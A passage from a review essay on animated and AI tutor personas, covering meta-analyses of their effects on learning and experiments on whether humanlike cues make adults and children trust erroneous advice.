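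Clark and Choi proposed giving the control group the same teaching by simpler means. If the character points at part of a diagram while a voice explains it, the control group should get the same voice and an arrow. Only the difference between those groups can be attributed to the character. They also wanted researchers to consider costs, because an animated character is much more expensive to produce than an arrow.

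*Cognitive and affective benefits of an animated pedagogical agent* (2006) compared two groups of college students, 74 in total, who studied English relative clauses with either an animated character or an arrow with a voice. The groups did not differ significantly in learning.

George Veletsianos replied that Clark and Choi had used a poorly chosen character, one with no connection to English grammar, and that a character's relevance and appearance affect whether it helps. This is a fair point about a single experiment, but it makes the case for characters harder to refute, since a defender can blame any disappointing result on the character used. Testing his claim requires a rule, set before the experiment, for which characters should work. In a later handbook chapter, *Pedagogical Agents* (2014), Veletsianos and Russell proposed studying characters in natural, open-ended settings over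 long periods. A year of classroom use could show whether students keep working with a character, but not whether an arrow would have done as well, which was Clark and Choi's question.

A recent experiment shows what a careful control looks like, and its result is more favourable to characters. In *Unpacking the Role of Embodied Pedagogical Agents in Multimedia Learning* (2026), college students learned how nerve cells transmit signals while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Five groups got the same lesson with a different aid:

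- a full animated character
- a hand that gestured
- colour on the relevant part
- an arrow
- no cue at all

The hand, the colour and the arrow are the plain alternatives that Clark and Choi had asked for. Students with the colour cue paid the most attention to the relevant parts of the lesson, but students with the character learned more than any of the other four groups. If directing attention were all that mattered, the colour group should have learned the most.

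The researchers also used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. It suggested that the character helped partly by increasing attention and making the lesson feel less demanding, and partly in some other way that may be social. This evidence is weaker because the researchers controlled who got a character but not who paid attention, so students who paid more attention may have differed in other ways.

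The result also complicates the finding of the 2019 gesture experiment on the same topic, in which only the character that pointed exactly helped. The two results are compatible if a character's presence helps only when the character also guides attention well.

A comparable experiment with a chat tutor would keep every hint and its timing the same and vary only the tutor's name, greeting and expressions of sympathy. Because sympathy adds words, one group would also need the same hints padded with neutral text to match the length. Keeping the hints constant is harder with a language model than with Herman, because instructing the model to be friendlier can change its answers as well as its tone.

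Other findings support Clark and Choi's suspicion that learning depends mostly on teaching methods. Zhang and colleagues found that methods that work for human teachers also worked when characters used them. They cite experiments by Johnson and colleagues in which children with little prior knowledge learned more from a character that directed their attention than from one that did not. Children who already knew more did not show that gain. An animated helper that stepped in repeatedly while children designed a computer game also led to fewer errors than one that stepped in once or not at all. In each case, the character helped by doing something a good teacher would do, and a tutor with very little persona could do the same.

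### What the meta-analyses add up to

Individual experiments with characters often have only a few dozen students in each group, too few to detect small effects reliably, so reviewers have pooled them. *Do pedagogical agents make a difference to student motivation and learning?* (2011), an early review by Steffi Heidig and Geraldine Clarebout, covered 39 studies. Only 15 of these compared a character with no character, and most of those found no difference in learning. Heidig and Clarebout thought researchers should ask which characters work for whom, and for what purpose, rather than whether characters work in general.

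Later reviews calculated average effects. *How Effective are Pedagogical Agents for Learning?* (2013) and *Effectiveness of multimedia pedagogical agents predicted by diverse theories* compared lessons with and without a character. *Virtual Characters Help K–12 Students Learn and Improve Motivation* (2025) calculated average effects for schoolchildren, using what its abstract calls the most comprehensive dataset to date. Zhang and colleagues quoted its main results before it was published.

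Others asked narrower questions. *Affect in embodied pedagogical agents* (2015) covered characters that express emotion. *Do Generative AI-Powered Pedagogical Agents Improve Learners' Academic Performance Effectively?* (Cheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) covered tutors that use generative AI. *The facts about the effects of pedagogical agents on learners' cognitive load* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covered mental load instead of learning. Brom and colleagues pooled experiments on pleasant colours and on faces drawn onto the teaching material, such as a virus with eyes, and excluded tutor characters.

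| Meta-analysis | What it pooled | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| *How Effective are Pedagogical Agents for Learning?* | 43 studies, 3,088 people | Learning *g* = 0.19 |
| *Effectiveness of multimedia pedagogical agents predicted by diverse theories* | 32 effect sizes, 2,104 people | Learning *g* = 0.20 |
| *Virtual Characters Help K–12 Students Learn and Improve Motivation* | Schoolchildren; 70 results on learning, 47 on motivation | Learning *g* = 0.42; motivation *g* = 0.48 |
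| *Affect in embodied pedagogical agents* | 30 results, 2,150 people | Motivation *r* = 0.35; retention *r* = 0.29; transfer *r* = 0.26 |
| Brom and colleagues | Faces and colours in materials; 33 samples, 2,924 people | Retention *d* = 0.39; transfer *d* = 0.33; intrinsic motivation *d* = 0.26 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Generative AI tutors; 27 studies | Academic performance *g* = 0.40 |
| Li and colleagues | 37 results from 24 papers | Cognitive load *g* = −0.05 |

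An effect of 0.20 is small but not trivial. If scores follow a bell curve, the average learner with a character would score higher than about 58% of learners without one. If you picked one learner at random from each group, the one with the character would have the higher score about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the character had no effect.

The effect of 0.42 among schoolchildren would move the average child to about the 66th percentile. The evidence is mixed on whether children benefit more than adults. The 2013 meta-analysis found that they did, but the 2021 one found no significant advantage for them. The 2025 analysis is larger but covered only schoolchildren, so it did not compare them with adults directly.

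The figures for emotional characters look even larger when converted to *d*, the scale used for characters in general. Assuming groups of equal size, a correlation of *r* = 0.35 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.75, and the results for retention and transfer correspond to about 0.61 and 0.54. These are roughly three to four times the average of 0.20 for characters in general. Expressing emotion may help a great deal, but these experiments may also have differed from the others in the quality of their characters, the length of their lessons or the strictness of their controls. An average across studies can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of emotion.

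The same problem affects most attempts to use meta-analyses to find out which cues matter. Moreno and colleagues randomly assigned students to speech or text and found that speech was better. The 2013 meta-analysis compared studies that happened to use one or the other and found larger benefits for characters that communicated in text. The 2021 one found that voice, movement and nonverbal communication appeared to make no difference. The randomised comparison is better evidence on speech versus text because its groups differed in little else. The 2021 analysis also found that two-dimensional characters tended to help more (*g* = 0.38) than three-dimensional ones (*g* = 0.11), so a more realistic tutor may not teach better.

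Cheng and colleagues' average benefit of 0.40 measures the effect of the whole tutor, including its explanations, hints, instant feedback and persona, so Clark and Choi's objection applies in full. In some of the 27 studies, researchers did not assign students at random. The average benefit was larger when a teacher directed the learning than when students worked by themselves, which matters for a chatbot that many students use at home.

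There is little evidence that tutor characters overwhelm learners. Li and colleagues estimated that characters reduced cognitive load by 0.05 standard deviations on average, which is close to zero. They report this effect as just significant (p = 0.046), although the confidence interval they print does not quite fit the estimate. Characters may still increase load in some lessons and reduce it in others. For example, the effect differed significantly depending on whether the character lectured or guided the learner.

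Brom and colleagues studied human features without a tutor, which makes their results a useful comparison. Faces and pleasant colours improved retention and transfer more than tutor characters improved learning on average in the 2013 and 2021 meta-analyses. They also made the material seem easier (*d* = −0.21 for perceived difficulty), but did not significantly change how much students thought they had learned or how much effort they reported. The effort result doesn't fit neatly with the idea that human features work by making students try harder. Brom and colleagues consider the mechanism unclear, and note that eyes in a picture may simply show learners where to look.

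Motivation was the original reason for building these characters. Lester and colleagues hoped that children would use the software more often and for longer, and that the benefits would build up over months and years. The meta-analyses show that learners report more motivation with a character, and the effect on schoolchildren's motivation is about as large as the effect on their learning. But a child who enjoys a cartoon insect for an hour may be bored with it by the third week. To test Lester's hope, researchers would need to record whether students come back, which a questionnaire at the end of a lesson can't measure.

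### Credibility without errors

Researchers in this area mainly treat trust as something designers should try to increase. Baylor and Ryu (2003), in *The effects of image and animation in enhancing pedagogical agent persona*, had 75 trainee teachers plan a lesson with help from on-screen mentors. They treated credibility as one of four parts of a good persona, along with being engaging, person-like and instructor-like. Lester and colleagues counted high believability ratings among Herman's successes, and Craig and Schroeder counted credibility in favour of the modern voice.

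Measuring believability without counting the wrong answers pupils accepted made sense for scripted tutors. If Herman is always right, a pupil who believes him more is better calibrated. The same rating is harder to interpret for an LLM tutor that is sometimes wrong. A persona that raises believability from 4.4 to 4.8 might help students accept good advice, or it might make them accept bad advice too. To find out, the researchers would have had to make Herman give bad advice on, say, two of the eight plants and record who followed it.

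None of the seven meta-analyses in the table reports an average effect on trust, let alone on trust measured against the tutor's accuracy. They pooled results on learning, motivation, feelings and mental load, because those are what the experiments measured. Designers therefore can't use them to determine whether a friendlier character makes students more likely to accept a tutor's mistake.

Developers have occasionally seen learners rely on tutor characters in practice. In Tactical Iraqi, a training game for language and culture, a character called Samia Faris was both the learner's teammate and coach. As a teammate she was always present, and the developers noticed that learners relied heavily on her to tell them what to do. In later courses they split the roles between two characters. The coach appeared in person at the start, gradually became less prominent, and was gone by the end, when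 learners had to show that they could manage without her.

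## Experiments on trust in humanlike agents, with adults and children

Researchers can't tell whether learners trust a tutor too much if the tutor is always right. They have therefore built agents that give wrong advice, in some experiments half the time or more, and varied how human the agents seem. Most of these agents classify ships, answer trivia questions or name toys instead of tutoring. But in these experiments researchers can measure what people do with advice as well as what they write on a questionnaire, and the two often differ.

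### Advice that becomes less reliable

de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016), in *Almost Human*, gave people advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and made the advice gradually less reliable. People's trust in the humanlike agents fell more slowly, which de Visser and colleagues called "trust resilience". The difference was larger when people were more uncertain. It mostly disappeared when the agents also behaved in humanlike ways to repair trust.

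Resilient trust helps a learner if the agent makes a few mistakes and then recovers, but it does harm if the agent stays unreliable. Suppose a tutor that used to be perfect is now right half the time, and two learners can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. For every 100 answers the tutor gives, a learner who still accepts 90% will accept 45 wrong ones, while a learner who has dropped to 60% will accept 30. A persona that kept the first learner at 90% would have made her calibration worse.

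*Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* (Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl, 2024), the closest test with tutors, found little resilience. Sixty people tried to work out what 96 foreign words meant. For each word, they guessed alone, saw an agent's recommendation, rated their trust and made a final choice, so the experiment recorded both attitude and behaviour. The agents were a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer, and their reliability fell from 100% to 67.5%, then 50%, then zero.

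Trust declined differently for different agents, but Hapsari and colleagues found little evidence that any agent was protected from losing trust. If the words were spread evenly, each agent gave only about six recommendations at each level of reliability, so a modest difference in how quickly people lost trust would have been hard to detect. The experiment, published as a short conference abstract, therefore failed to replicate the earlier finding but does not refute it.

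A larger experiment separated an agent's looks from its usefulness. In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023), 98 undergraduates classified ships through a simulated submarine periscope, with advice from a talking system called SAM. SAM was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. Some students saw SAM as a humanoid robot and others saw only a camera lens. The researchers chose the robot's face by asking other people which of ten looked most competent and trustworthy.

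Students found the humanoid more humanlike, but Carter and colleagues found no evidence that it changed how much students said they trusted SAM, how accurately they accepted and rejected its advice, or how confident they were when they accepted it. Random rises and falls in SAM's voice also made it seem more human without improving any of these measures. These measures improved only when the rises and falls indicated which advice was doubtful.

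Carter and colleagues also reviewed earlier work and concluded that humanlike features have an inconsistent and often small effect on trust, which usually appears only in questionnaires. They cite a meta-analysis of 25 studies from 1996 to 2005 in which the presence of a humanlike face accounted for about 2% of the variation in both self-reported and behavioural trust. In one later study of a computer tutor, humanlike features lowered self-reported trust. Design may affect people's responses to robots differently from their responses to pictures on a screen. Xu (2023) ran two meta-analyses of social robots and found small effects overall, but medium-to-large effects of faces and movement on trust and on the sense that somebody is there.

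### Warmth, competence and trust ratings

SAM had a face and a voice but did not converse with people. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) used a working chatbot, Google's Gemini 2.0, and instructed it to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of warmth and competence. Fifty-eight people, mostly of university age, talked to all nine combinations about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships, and rated each on seven-point scales.

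Increasing the chatbot's warmth from minimal to maximal made it seem more human by 1.3 points, while competence made no significant difference to that rating. Competence had the larger effect on trust, raising it by 2.3 points from minimal to maximal, compared with 0.6 for warmth. *Interactions with Pseudo Sapiens*, a 2025 thesis based on videos of artificial agents, similarly suggests that people base trust more on performance than on humanlike looks or behaviour.

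The smaller effect, that of warmth, is still a concern for tutoring. As far as the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues could detect, a friendly manner raised trust in an incompetent chatbot about as much as in a capable one, and the incompetent chatbot did not deserve that extra trust. Nearly all of the increase came between minimal and medium warmth, and further warmth added almost nothing.

Another 57 people in the same study talked to chatbots that varied in two kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy, or working out what the other person thinks or feels, raised trust by about half a point. Affective empathy, or sharing the other person's feelings, made the chatbot seem more human but had no significant effect on trust. A tutor might show cognitive empathy by noticing that a student has confused area with perimeter, and affective empathy by telling her that it feels her frustration.

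All these results come from questionnaires. The participants also used nine versions of the chatbot in one session, which made it easy to compare the versions. A student whose only tutor is always about equally friendly may hardly notice its warmth.

The research on videos presenting language models as machines, tools or companions also measured behaviour. The companion video changed how much of a mind viewers saw in the models but did not make viewers trust them more. On a seven-point scale, trust in the models' output averaged 4.31 after the companion video and 4.77 after the tool video, with the other groups in between.

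In a second experiment, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues showed the videos to 604 new people, who then answered eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers. A fictitious language model called Theta gave an answer and an explanation for each. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Separately, half of the explanations contradicted themselves, for instance by including the claims that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and that diving there is completely banned.

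The companion framing changed what people thought a language model was, but how often they gave the same answer as Theta did not differ significantly between videos. The rates ranged from 74.4% after the tool video to 76.6% after the companion video.

All groups agreed with Theta less when its explanation contradicted itself, and the machine video's one effect on behaviour was to make this drop larger. People who had watched it agreed with 87% of the consistent answers and 57% of the inconsistent ones, compared with 85% and 62% across all groups. Describing the software as a machine may therefore help people read its answers more critically. In this experiment, though, the extra care could not make them more accurate, because contradictions were as common in right answers as in wrong ones.

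Participants agreed with about 80% of Theta's wrong answers and 71% of its right ones, a difference that was not significant. Those rates imply that they got roughly 45% of the questions right, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Dharmasiri and colleagues think some participants already held the wrong beliefs, so agreement overstates how much Theta persuaded them. Still, Theta was text-only, with no face and little personality, so people went along with its errors without needing a persona.

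### Liking one agent and following another

Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend* describes four experiments by Sidney Scott-Sharoni, a psychologist who completed her doctorate at the university in 2025. She expected people to follow the agents they liked, but she found the reverse.

In one experiment, people answered trivia questions, saw an AI's response and decided whether to change their answer. The more humanlike they rated the agent, the less often they changed their answer. A second experiment used an AI with a voice and asked people for moral judgements, such as what to do after a restaurant undercharges you. People liked the humanlike agent better but followed the robotic one more.

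The third experiment was a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. Scott-Sharoni predicted that people would retaliate against a humanlike partner that did not cooperate. People playing with the humanlike agent did become less cooperative over time, while those playing with the robotic agent cooperated at a steady rate. The fourth experiment simulated a self-driving car, and people did not consistently obey either kind of agent.

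The likely reason, according to Georgia Tech, is automation bias, since people tend to see machines as more objective than humans.

These results deserve as much weight as de Visser's, because they concern what people did. But the university's article doesn't report sample sizes, effect sizes or how often the advice was right. The last omission matters most for a tutor, because the same finding could mean that a humanlike persona protects students from a tutor's mistakes or that it makes them ignore good help. Georgia Tech concludes that robotic agents are better when safety depends on compliance, as with a robotic guide dog, but a student who follows a robotic tutor's advice to change a correct answer is worse off.

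Research from before language models also found that people don't always follow the agents they rate most highly. *Mobile Health Interventions*, a review of software that builds relationships with patients, describes a conformity experiment by Lee and Nass. Undergraduates saw the opinions of fictional participants presented in a text box, beside a stick figure, or by a fully animated character. They rated the animated character the most trustworthy and competent, but conformed most to the opinions in the text box.

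In other experiments, humanlike cues either had no effect on behaviour or increased conformity. The thesis *Do not fear your robot overlords* describes two experiments in which people watched a video of a crime and then read a misleading witness statement, supposedly prepared by a robot. Whether the robot looked human, mechanical or something in between did not affect how much the statement misled people. Donna Schreuter and colleagues ran a general knowledge quiz in which a virtual assistant tried to influence people's final answers, using text, a robotic voice or a humanlike voice. People changed their answers significantly more often in response to the humanlike voice than to text.

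The table sets the adult experiments side by side where it is clear which kind of measure they used.

| Experiment | What differed | Questionnaire | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadambi and colleagues | Warmth of a chatbot | More trust | Not measured |
| Dharmasiri and colleagues | Companion or tool video | Less trust after the companion video | No significant difference |
| Carter and colleagues | Humanoid or camera lens | No difference | No difference |
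| Scott-Sharoni, moral judgements | Humanlike or robotic agent | Humanlike agent liked more | Robotic agent followed more |
| Lee and Nass | Animated character or text box | Character trusted more | Text box followed more |
| Schreuter | Humanlike voice or text | No result reported | Humanlike voice followed more |

### What could reconcile the results

Some of the disagreement comes from how studies measure trust. It is easy to say that you like an agent or trust it in general, but changing an answer means admitting that you were wrong. People can therefore rate a friendly agent highly and still keep their own answer. This explains why questionnaires favour humanlike agents more often than behavioural measures do, but not why the behavioural results conflict with one another.

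The agents also differed in ways other than humanness. Schreuter's clear result comes from comparing a human voice with silent text, so the effect could be due to hearing the advice aloud rather than to the voice sounding human. Speech made a simulated language model seem more humanlike to the 2,165 American adults in *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024).

Scott-Sharoni's trivia result has a different complication, because it relates people's behaviour to their own ratings of the agent. People who see more humanness in an agent may also differ in other ways, such as knowing more trivia or having less experience of computers. The moral-judgement result is less open to this objection because it comes from a comparison of two agents.

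Scott-Sharoni's participants followed the robotic agent more than the humanlike one on moral questions too. This is evidence against the explanation that people defer to machines on facts, because facts seem suited to machines, but prefer humanlike advisers on personal or moral questions.

Timing may explain more of the difference between these results. If people expect a machine to be accurate, they will follow it readily at first and lose faith quickly when it errs. If they expect a humanlike agent to be fallible, they may follow it less at first but forgive more. People would then trust the robotic agent more in a short experiment with few visible mistakes, as in some of Scott-Sharoni's, and the humanlike agent more in a long one where the advice deteriorates, as in de Visser's. Nobody has shown that trust reverses in this way. Researchers could test it by having both kinds of tutor make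 the same errors over several weeks and recording whether students accept each answer.

The prisoner's dilemma results don't fit this account well, since people became less forgiving of the humanlike partner over time. But refusing to cooperate looks more deliberate than getting a ship's heading wrong. People may forgive a humanlike agent for incompetence but punish it for apparent bad intentions. A student might then overlook a friendly tutor's arithmetic mistake but resent the tutor for withholding an answer.

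All of these experiments also gave participants advice on every question, so they didn't test whether people would choose to ask the tutor, a decision students make every day. One student interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* knew that AI made mistakes but liked using it without anyone judging, and admitted, "I use it way more than I probably should."

That study, from January 2026, did not vary how human the AI seemed. Its eight participants, all graduate students in computer science, compared the human and AI explanations first without labels, then with true labels and with swapped labels, in varying order. Its finding about reliance is based on what they said about their habits, as in a questionnaire, rather than on records of their use. But it suggests a drawback of humanlike personas that advice experiments can't detect. If students like AI because nobody is judging them,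 a tutor that seems to have opinions about them might drive some away.

### How children decide whom to believe

Children can't fill in a trust questionnaire designed for adults, so developmental psychologists measure their trust by observing whom they believe. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes the standard method, the selective-trust task.

The child first meets two informants, who name several familiar objects. One informant is always right, and the other is always wrong, calling a cup a ball, for example. The researcher then brings out an unfamiliar object, such as an odd piece of plumbing. The informants give it different made-up names, and the child decides which name to accept. A child who ignored the informants' records would choose the accurate one about half the time.

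The choice between informants is a behavioural measure of whether trust follows accuracy. Children from about age 4 usually choose the informant who was right before. *Shall I Trust You?*, an experiment on children's trust in robots, cites early work in which 4-year-olds did this but 3-year-olds did not. The paper links this difference to children's growing ability to reason about what other people know.

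To study trust in humanlike agents, researchers replace one of the informants with a robot. They can then test whether humanness or accuracy matters more to trust by having the robot give the correct names and the person give incorrect ones.

The New Daily (2023) reports an experiment with children aged 3 and 5. A woman misnamed familiar objects, while Nao, a small humanoid robot, named them correctly. The 5-year-olds then tended to accept the robot's name for a new object. When the researchers repeated the test with Cozmo, a robot shaped like a little truck, the older children again tended to follow the robot. By age 5, then, children could trust an accurate robot over an inaccurate person, even when the robot did not look human.

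In *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant* (Li and Yow, 2024), 120 children aged 3 to 5 in Singapore each watched a single informant, either a robot or an adult, name familiar objects, all correctly or all incorrectly. The researchers then checked whether each child would accept new names from the same informant. This design can show how far a child trusts an inaccurate informant when there is no better one to choose, which is closer to sitting alone with a tutor.

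Li and Yow found that children of all ages trusted an accurate robot about as much as an accurate adult. When the informant was inaccurate, younger children trusted an adult more than a robot, but older children did not.

Older children do not always judge informants by accuracy alone. PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* covers an experiment in which children could turn to a human or a robot. They preferred whichever had been reliable. When both had been reliable, they leaned towards the robot, but this preference was stronger in younger children, and older ones moved towards the human. Because the two informants were equally accurate, this shows a social preference rather than misplaced trust.

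The British Psychological Society, describing an experiment on robot teachers, reports that accuracy alone was not enough for young children to trust a robot's statements. Cues suggesting that the robot could think for itself also mattered, and might help a 3-year-old learn from a good robot. The same account notes that educational devices range from humanoid robots to disembodied voices like Apple's Siri, and that researchers still need to find out how much of a mind a child must perceive. Results with robots therefore don't settle how a child treats a voice assistant, which can sound thoughtful but has no face or body.

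The task is a limited model of tutoring because children can judge the informants by what they already know, such as what a cup is. A tutor's mistakes usually concern something the child has not learned yet, so the child may not be able to tell how accurate the tutor has been. Experiments that plant errors in a lesson address this problem more directly.

### School-age children and robots with different minds

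By the early school years, children start to distinguish a kind robot from a knowledgeable one. In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) showed children aged 6 to 9 pictures of Nao robots that differed only in colour and description. One was described as able to understand and remember things, another as able to feel happiness and love, a third as able to feel hunger and pain, and a control robot as able to do none of these. In all, 287 children took part in three experiments.

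In the first experiment, children rated robots from 0 to 3 on a questionnaire. They rated the robot with emotions, such as love, as the nicest (2.55). They wanted to learn from all three robots with some kind of mind more than from the control robot, and rated the thinking robot (2.25) and the emotional robot (2.07) about equally as teachers.

The last experiment asked children to choose which robot to trust and found a sharper distinction. Children trusted the thinking robot over the emotional one for factual information, but not in social situations. Across the experiments, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi found that children's evaluations of the robots began to diverge between ages 7 and 8, and diverged more with age. A friendly persona might therefore give a 6-year-old more reason to believe a tutor's facts than it would give a 9-year-old. However, the children judged the robots only from descriptions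 and never saw one get anything right or wrong, so the experiment can't show whether a warm robot's mistakes would have reduced their trust in it.

*A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots* (Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2021) pooled 20 studies in which children met a physical robot. It separated social trust, such as whether a child would tell the robot a secret, from competency trust, which is whether the robot seems capable and reliable. Competency trust matters more for over-reliance on a tutor.

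When Stower and colleagues analysed competency trust alone, humanlike features had a small positive effect that was not significant (*d* = 0.17). When they analysed competency and social trust together, the effect became negative and significant (*d* = −0.26), meaning that children placed less trust in more humanlike robots. They called this evidence tentative. Because the estimate changes sign with the choice of model, it is not a sound basis for design.

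The studies were also far too small. Those that compared separate groups of children on competency trust averaged 40 participants, which gave them about an 11% chance of detecting an effect of the size estimated. An 80% chance would have required 558 children in each group.

Another problem is that the meta-analysis classed robots that made errors as humanlike, because people tend to see a robot that errs as more human. This is reasonable for studying impressions, but it mixes how human a robot seems with how often it is right, which a study of calibration has to keep separate.

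The negative effect came from studies that asked children what they thought (*d* = −0.27). In studies that observed children's behavior, the estimate was close to zero (*d* = 0.02), but too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Children also liked the more humanlike option, which was sometimes an actual human, less on average (*d* = −0.54). So the adult pattern, in which people like the humanlike agent more but follow it no more or even less, may not apply to children and robots.

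### Young children with an AI toy

The robots in these experiments mostly followed a script, and a hidden researcher often operated them. Toys that use generative AI hold unscripted conversations with children who have only begun to learn what a friend is. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes a study, published in 2026, in which researchers filmed 14 young children playing with Gabbo, a talking soft toy, at children's centres in London, then interviewed each child with a parent.

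Children hugged and kissed the toy, Gabbo, and told it that they loved it, and one suggested playing hide-and-seek. Several became visibly frustrated when it mistook their parents' voices for theirs or did not respond to interruptions. When a 3-year-old told Gabbo that she was sad, it misheard her, replied that it was a happy little bot and changed the subject.

The study was observational and had no plainer toy for comparison, so it is unclear whether the children's affection came from Gabbo's conversation or its soft body. Children have always hugged toys. Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, stressed that the reactions might reflect vivid imaginations. She worries that children may confide in a toy instead of an adult and get no comfort from either.

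The University of Cambridge account includes no measure of whether children believed what Gabbo told them. Their affection for the toy is not evidence that they did, because a child might love it and still correct it when it calls a cup a ball. Researchers could test whether children believe Gabbo by using it as one of the informants in the selective-trust task.

### Trust beyond the record of accuracy

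To test whether humanlike cues earn an agent more trust than it deserves, researchers must give two agents the same record and vary the cues. In adults, the behavioural evidence from such tests is mixed and mostly weak. De Visser and colleagues found that people kept trusting humanlike agents for longer as the agents' performance declined. Hapsari and colleagues could not clearly reproduce this with tutors, and a humanoid face did not increase trust in SAM. However, warmth raised trust ratings whether or not the chatbot was competent, so adults can say they trust an agent more than its record warrants, even when their behaviour does not show it.

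The clearest case is very young children, who kept believing a person who was repeatedly wrong more than they believed an equally wrong robot. But the humanlike agent was a real person, so we can't conclude that 3-year-olds would be as trusting of a machine with a human name and a gentle voice. Makers of AI toys most need an experiment that tests this.

Experience should weaken any such effect. Carter and colleagues argue that a humanlike appearance may raise people's expectations at first, but that they revise them as they learn when the system fails. They cite a study in which novices put more trust in robots with humanlike head movements until they understood what the robots could do. A student who checks her answers against the back of the book can learn when a tutor is wrong, but a beginner alone with a chatbot may not, because she can't see which of its answers were wrong. Her first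 impression of the persona could therefore last much longer than in a laboratory where the failures are easy to spot.

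## Experiments on what learners end up believing

In some experiments, researchers gave beginners a tutor that was sometimes wrong and then tested what they believed. Because the researchers knew the right answers, they could measure over-reliance more directly than a trust rating does. But in most of these experiments, the tutor had the same persona for every learner. The researchers varied how often the tutor was wrong or how readily it agreed with the learner, so the results are better evidence of the harm caused by errors than of whether a friendly manner adds to it.

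### Planted errors in a statistics lesson

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topic. The 177 participants, who included college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could use the chatbot, an online textbook and search engines. Every chatbot reply had a button for reporting a problem, and the researchers offered a small bonus to encourage reports (Stevens News, *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?*, 2025).

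Learners had only about a 15% chance of correctly reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right on average, compared with 60 to 66% in a group whose chatbot made none. Using the midpoints of these ranges, errors reduced the number of correct answers by more than half.

A learner can notice an error without pressing a button, so the 15% may understate how many errors learners noticed. But if they had noticed most of the errors, they would probably not have done so badly on the problems.

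The practice scores have a different weakness. Learners had access to the chatbot during practice, so they may have copied wrong answers that they would not still believe a week later. Li and colleagues did find that undetected errors harmed learning outcomes and self-efficacy, a learner's confidence in their own ability. The harm to self-efficacy is surprising because learners who miss an error have no obvious reason to feel that anything went wrong. Perhaps some realised that their answers were wrong and blamed themselves.

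The study was also quasi-experimental, so which learners saw the errors was not purely random. Learners chose what to ask, and those who asked most may already have been struggling. The researchers used statistical modelling to adjust for such differences, but could only adjust for those they had measured.

Some learners checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew, so they could miss an error that matched a wrong belief they held. Others were new to the topic and assumed the chatbot knew better. Learners who trusted the chatbot less correctly reported its errors more often.

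Li's result seems to conflict with the 1993 experiment that Lee and See cite, in which more trusting people caught more of the automation's failures. But that experiment measured a general tendency to trust automation, while Li's result concerns trust in one particular chatbot. People who generally trust automation can still be wary of a particular machine when they have reason to be.

Tiffany Li, who led the study, thinks this trust comes partly from how eloquent and confident chatbots sound. That is plausible, but her team did not compare an eloquent chatbot with a plain one. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) have since explored uncertainty and brevity as possible remedies.

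According to Stevens News, people with less experience of chatbots and non-native English speakers were less likely to report the chatbot's errors. When the chatbot was wrong, practice scores fell more for women and for people who started out knowing less statistics. Li suggests that teachers might keep such a chatbot out of a course until students have learned the basics, but that would withhold it from the students who most want help.

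AI tutors make errors even when researchers don't plant them. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examined 2,389 pieces of feedback that GPT-4 wrote on a mock statistics exam in Munich. About 7% contained errors, even though the lecturers had supplied the correct answers. That is an average of two to three errors for each of the 70 students. Some were small technical slips, and others were misleading explanations of a concept.

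The platform instructed GPT-4 to use positive, motivating language throughout, so its mistakes probably came in the same encouraging tone as the rest of its replies. This version of GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models probably make fewer such errors. Rarer errors do less harm overall, but they also give students less reason to check the tutor's answers.

In a small study, physics students gave LLM feedback similar ratings for correctness whether it was right or wrong. *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025) reports that they rated its correctness at 4.3 out of 5 in the 27 cases where it was correct and 4.0 in the nine where it was not. The difference was not significant, but nine cases are too few to rule out a real difference. Only two students mentioned errors in their written comments.

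### Wrong feedback that learners noticed

A mathematics experiment published in the same year as Li's seems to contradict it. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners on an online learning platform to four groups, all of which worked on 12 problems. One group received accurate feedback written by a language model, another received feedback with errors half the time, a third received feedback with errors every time, and the last received no feedback. The researchers measured learning as the change in scores on the same questions before and after each lesson.

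Steinbach and colleagues found that learners improved significantly whether their feedback was always accurate or always contained errors, and both groups gained significantly more than the group with no feedback. They do not list the group whose feedback contained errors half the time among those that improved significantly.

They suggest that the learners who got constant errors in their feedback noticed something was wrong and thought harder. These learners spent more time on the problems than the group without feedback and reported more confusion. Across the groups, learners rated feedback as less accurate when it contained more errors.

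This could work with the tutor that says 6 ÷ ½ is 3. A student who doubts the answer can count the half-pizzas in six pizzas, get 12, and understand division by a fraction better than if she had just read the right answer. Studies cited in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) similarly found that students who worked on correcting faulty solutions understood the ideas more deeply than students who studied only correct ones. But unlike a student asked to correct a solution, a student using a chatbot usually doesn't know there is a mistake to find.

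Learners who already knew more mathematics were better at recognising wrong feedback as inaccurate. If noticing errors produced the learning, these learners should also have benefited more from the wrong feedback, but Steinbach and colleagues found no such difference in learning gains. The study may have had too few learners to detect one, or something other than noticing errors may have helped.

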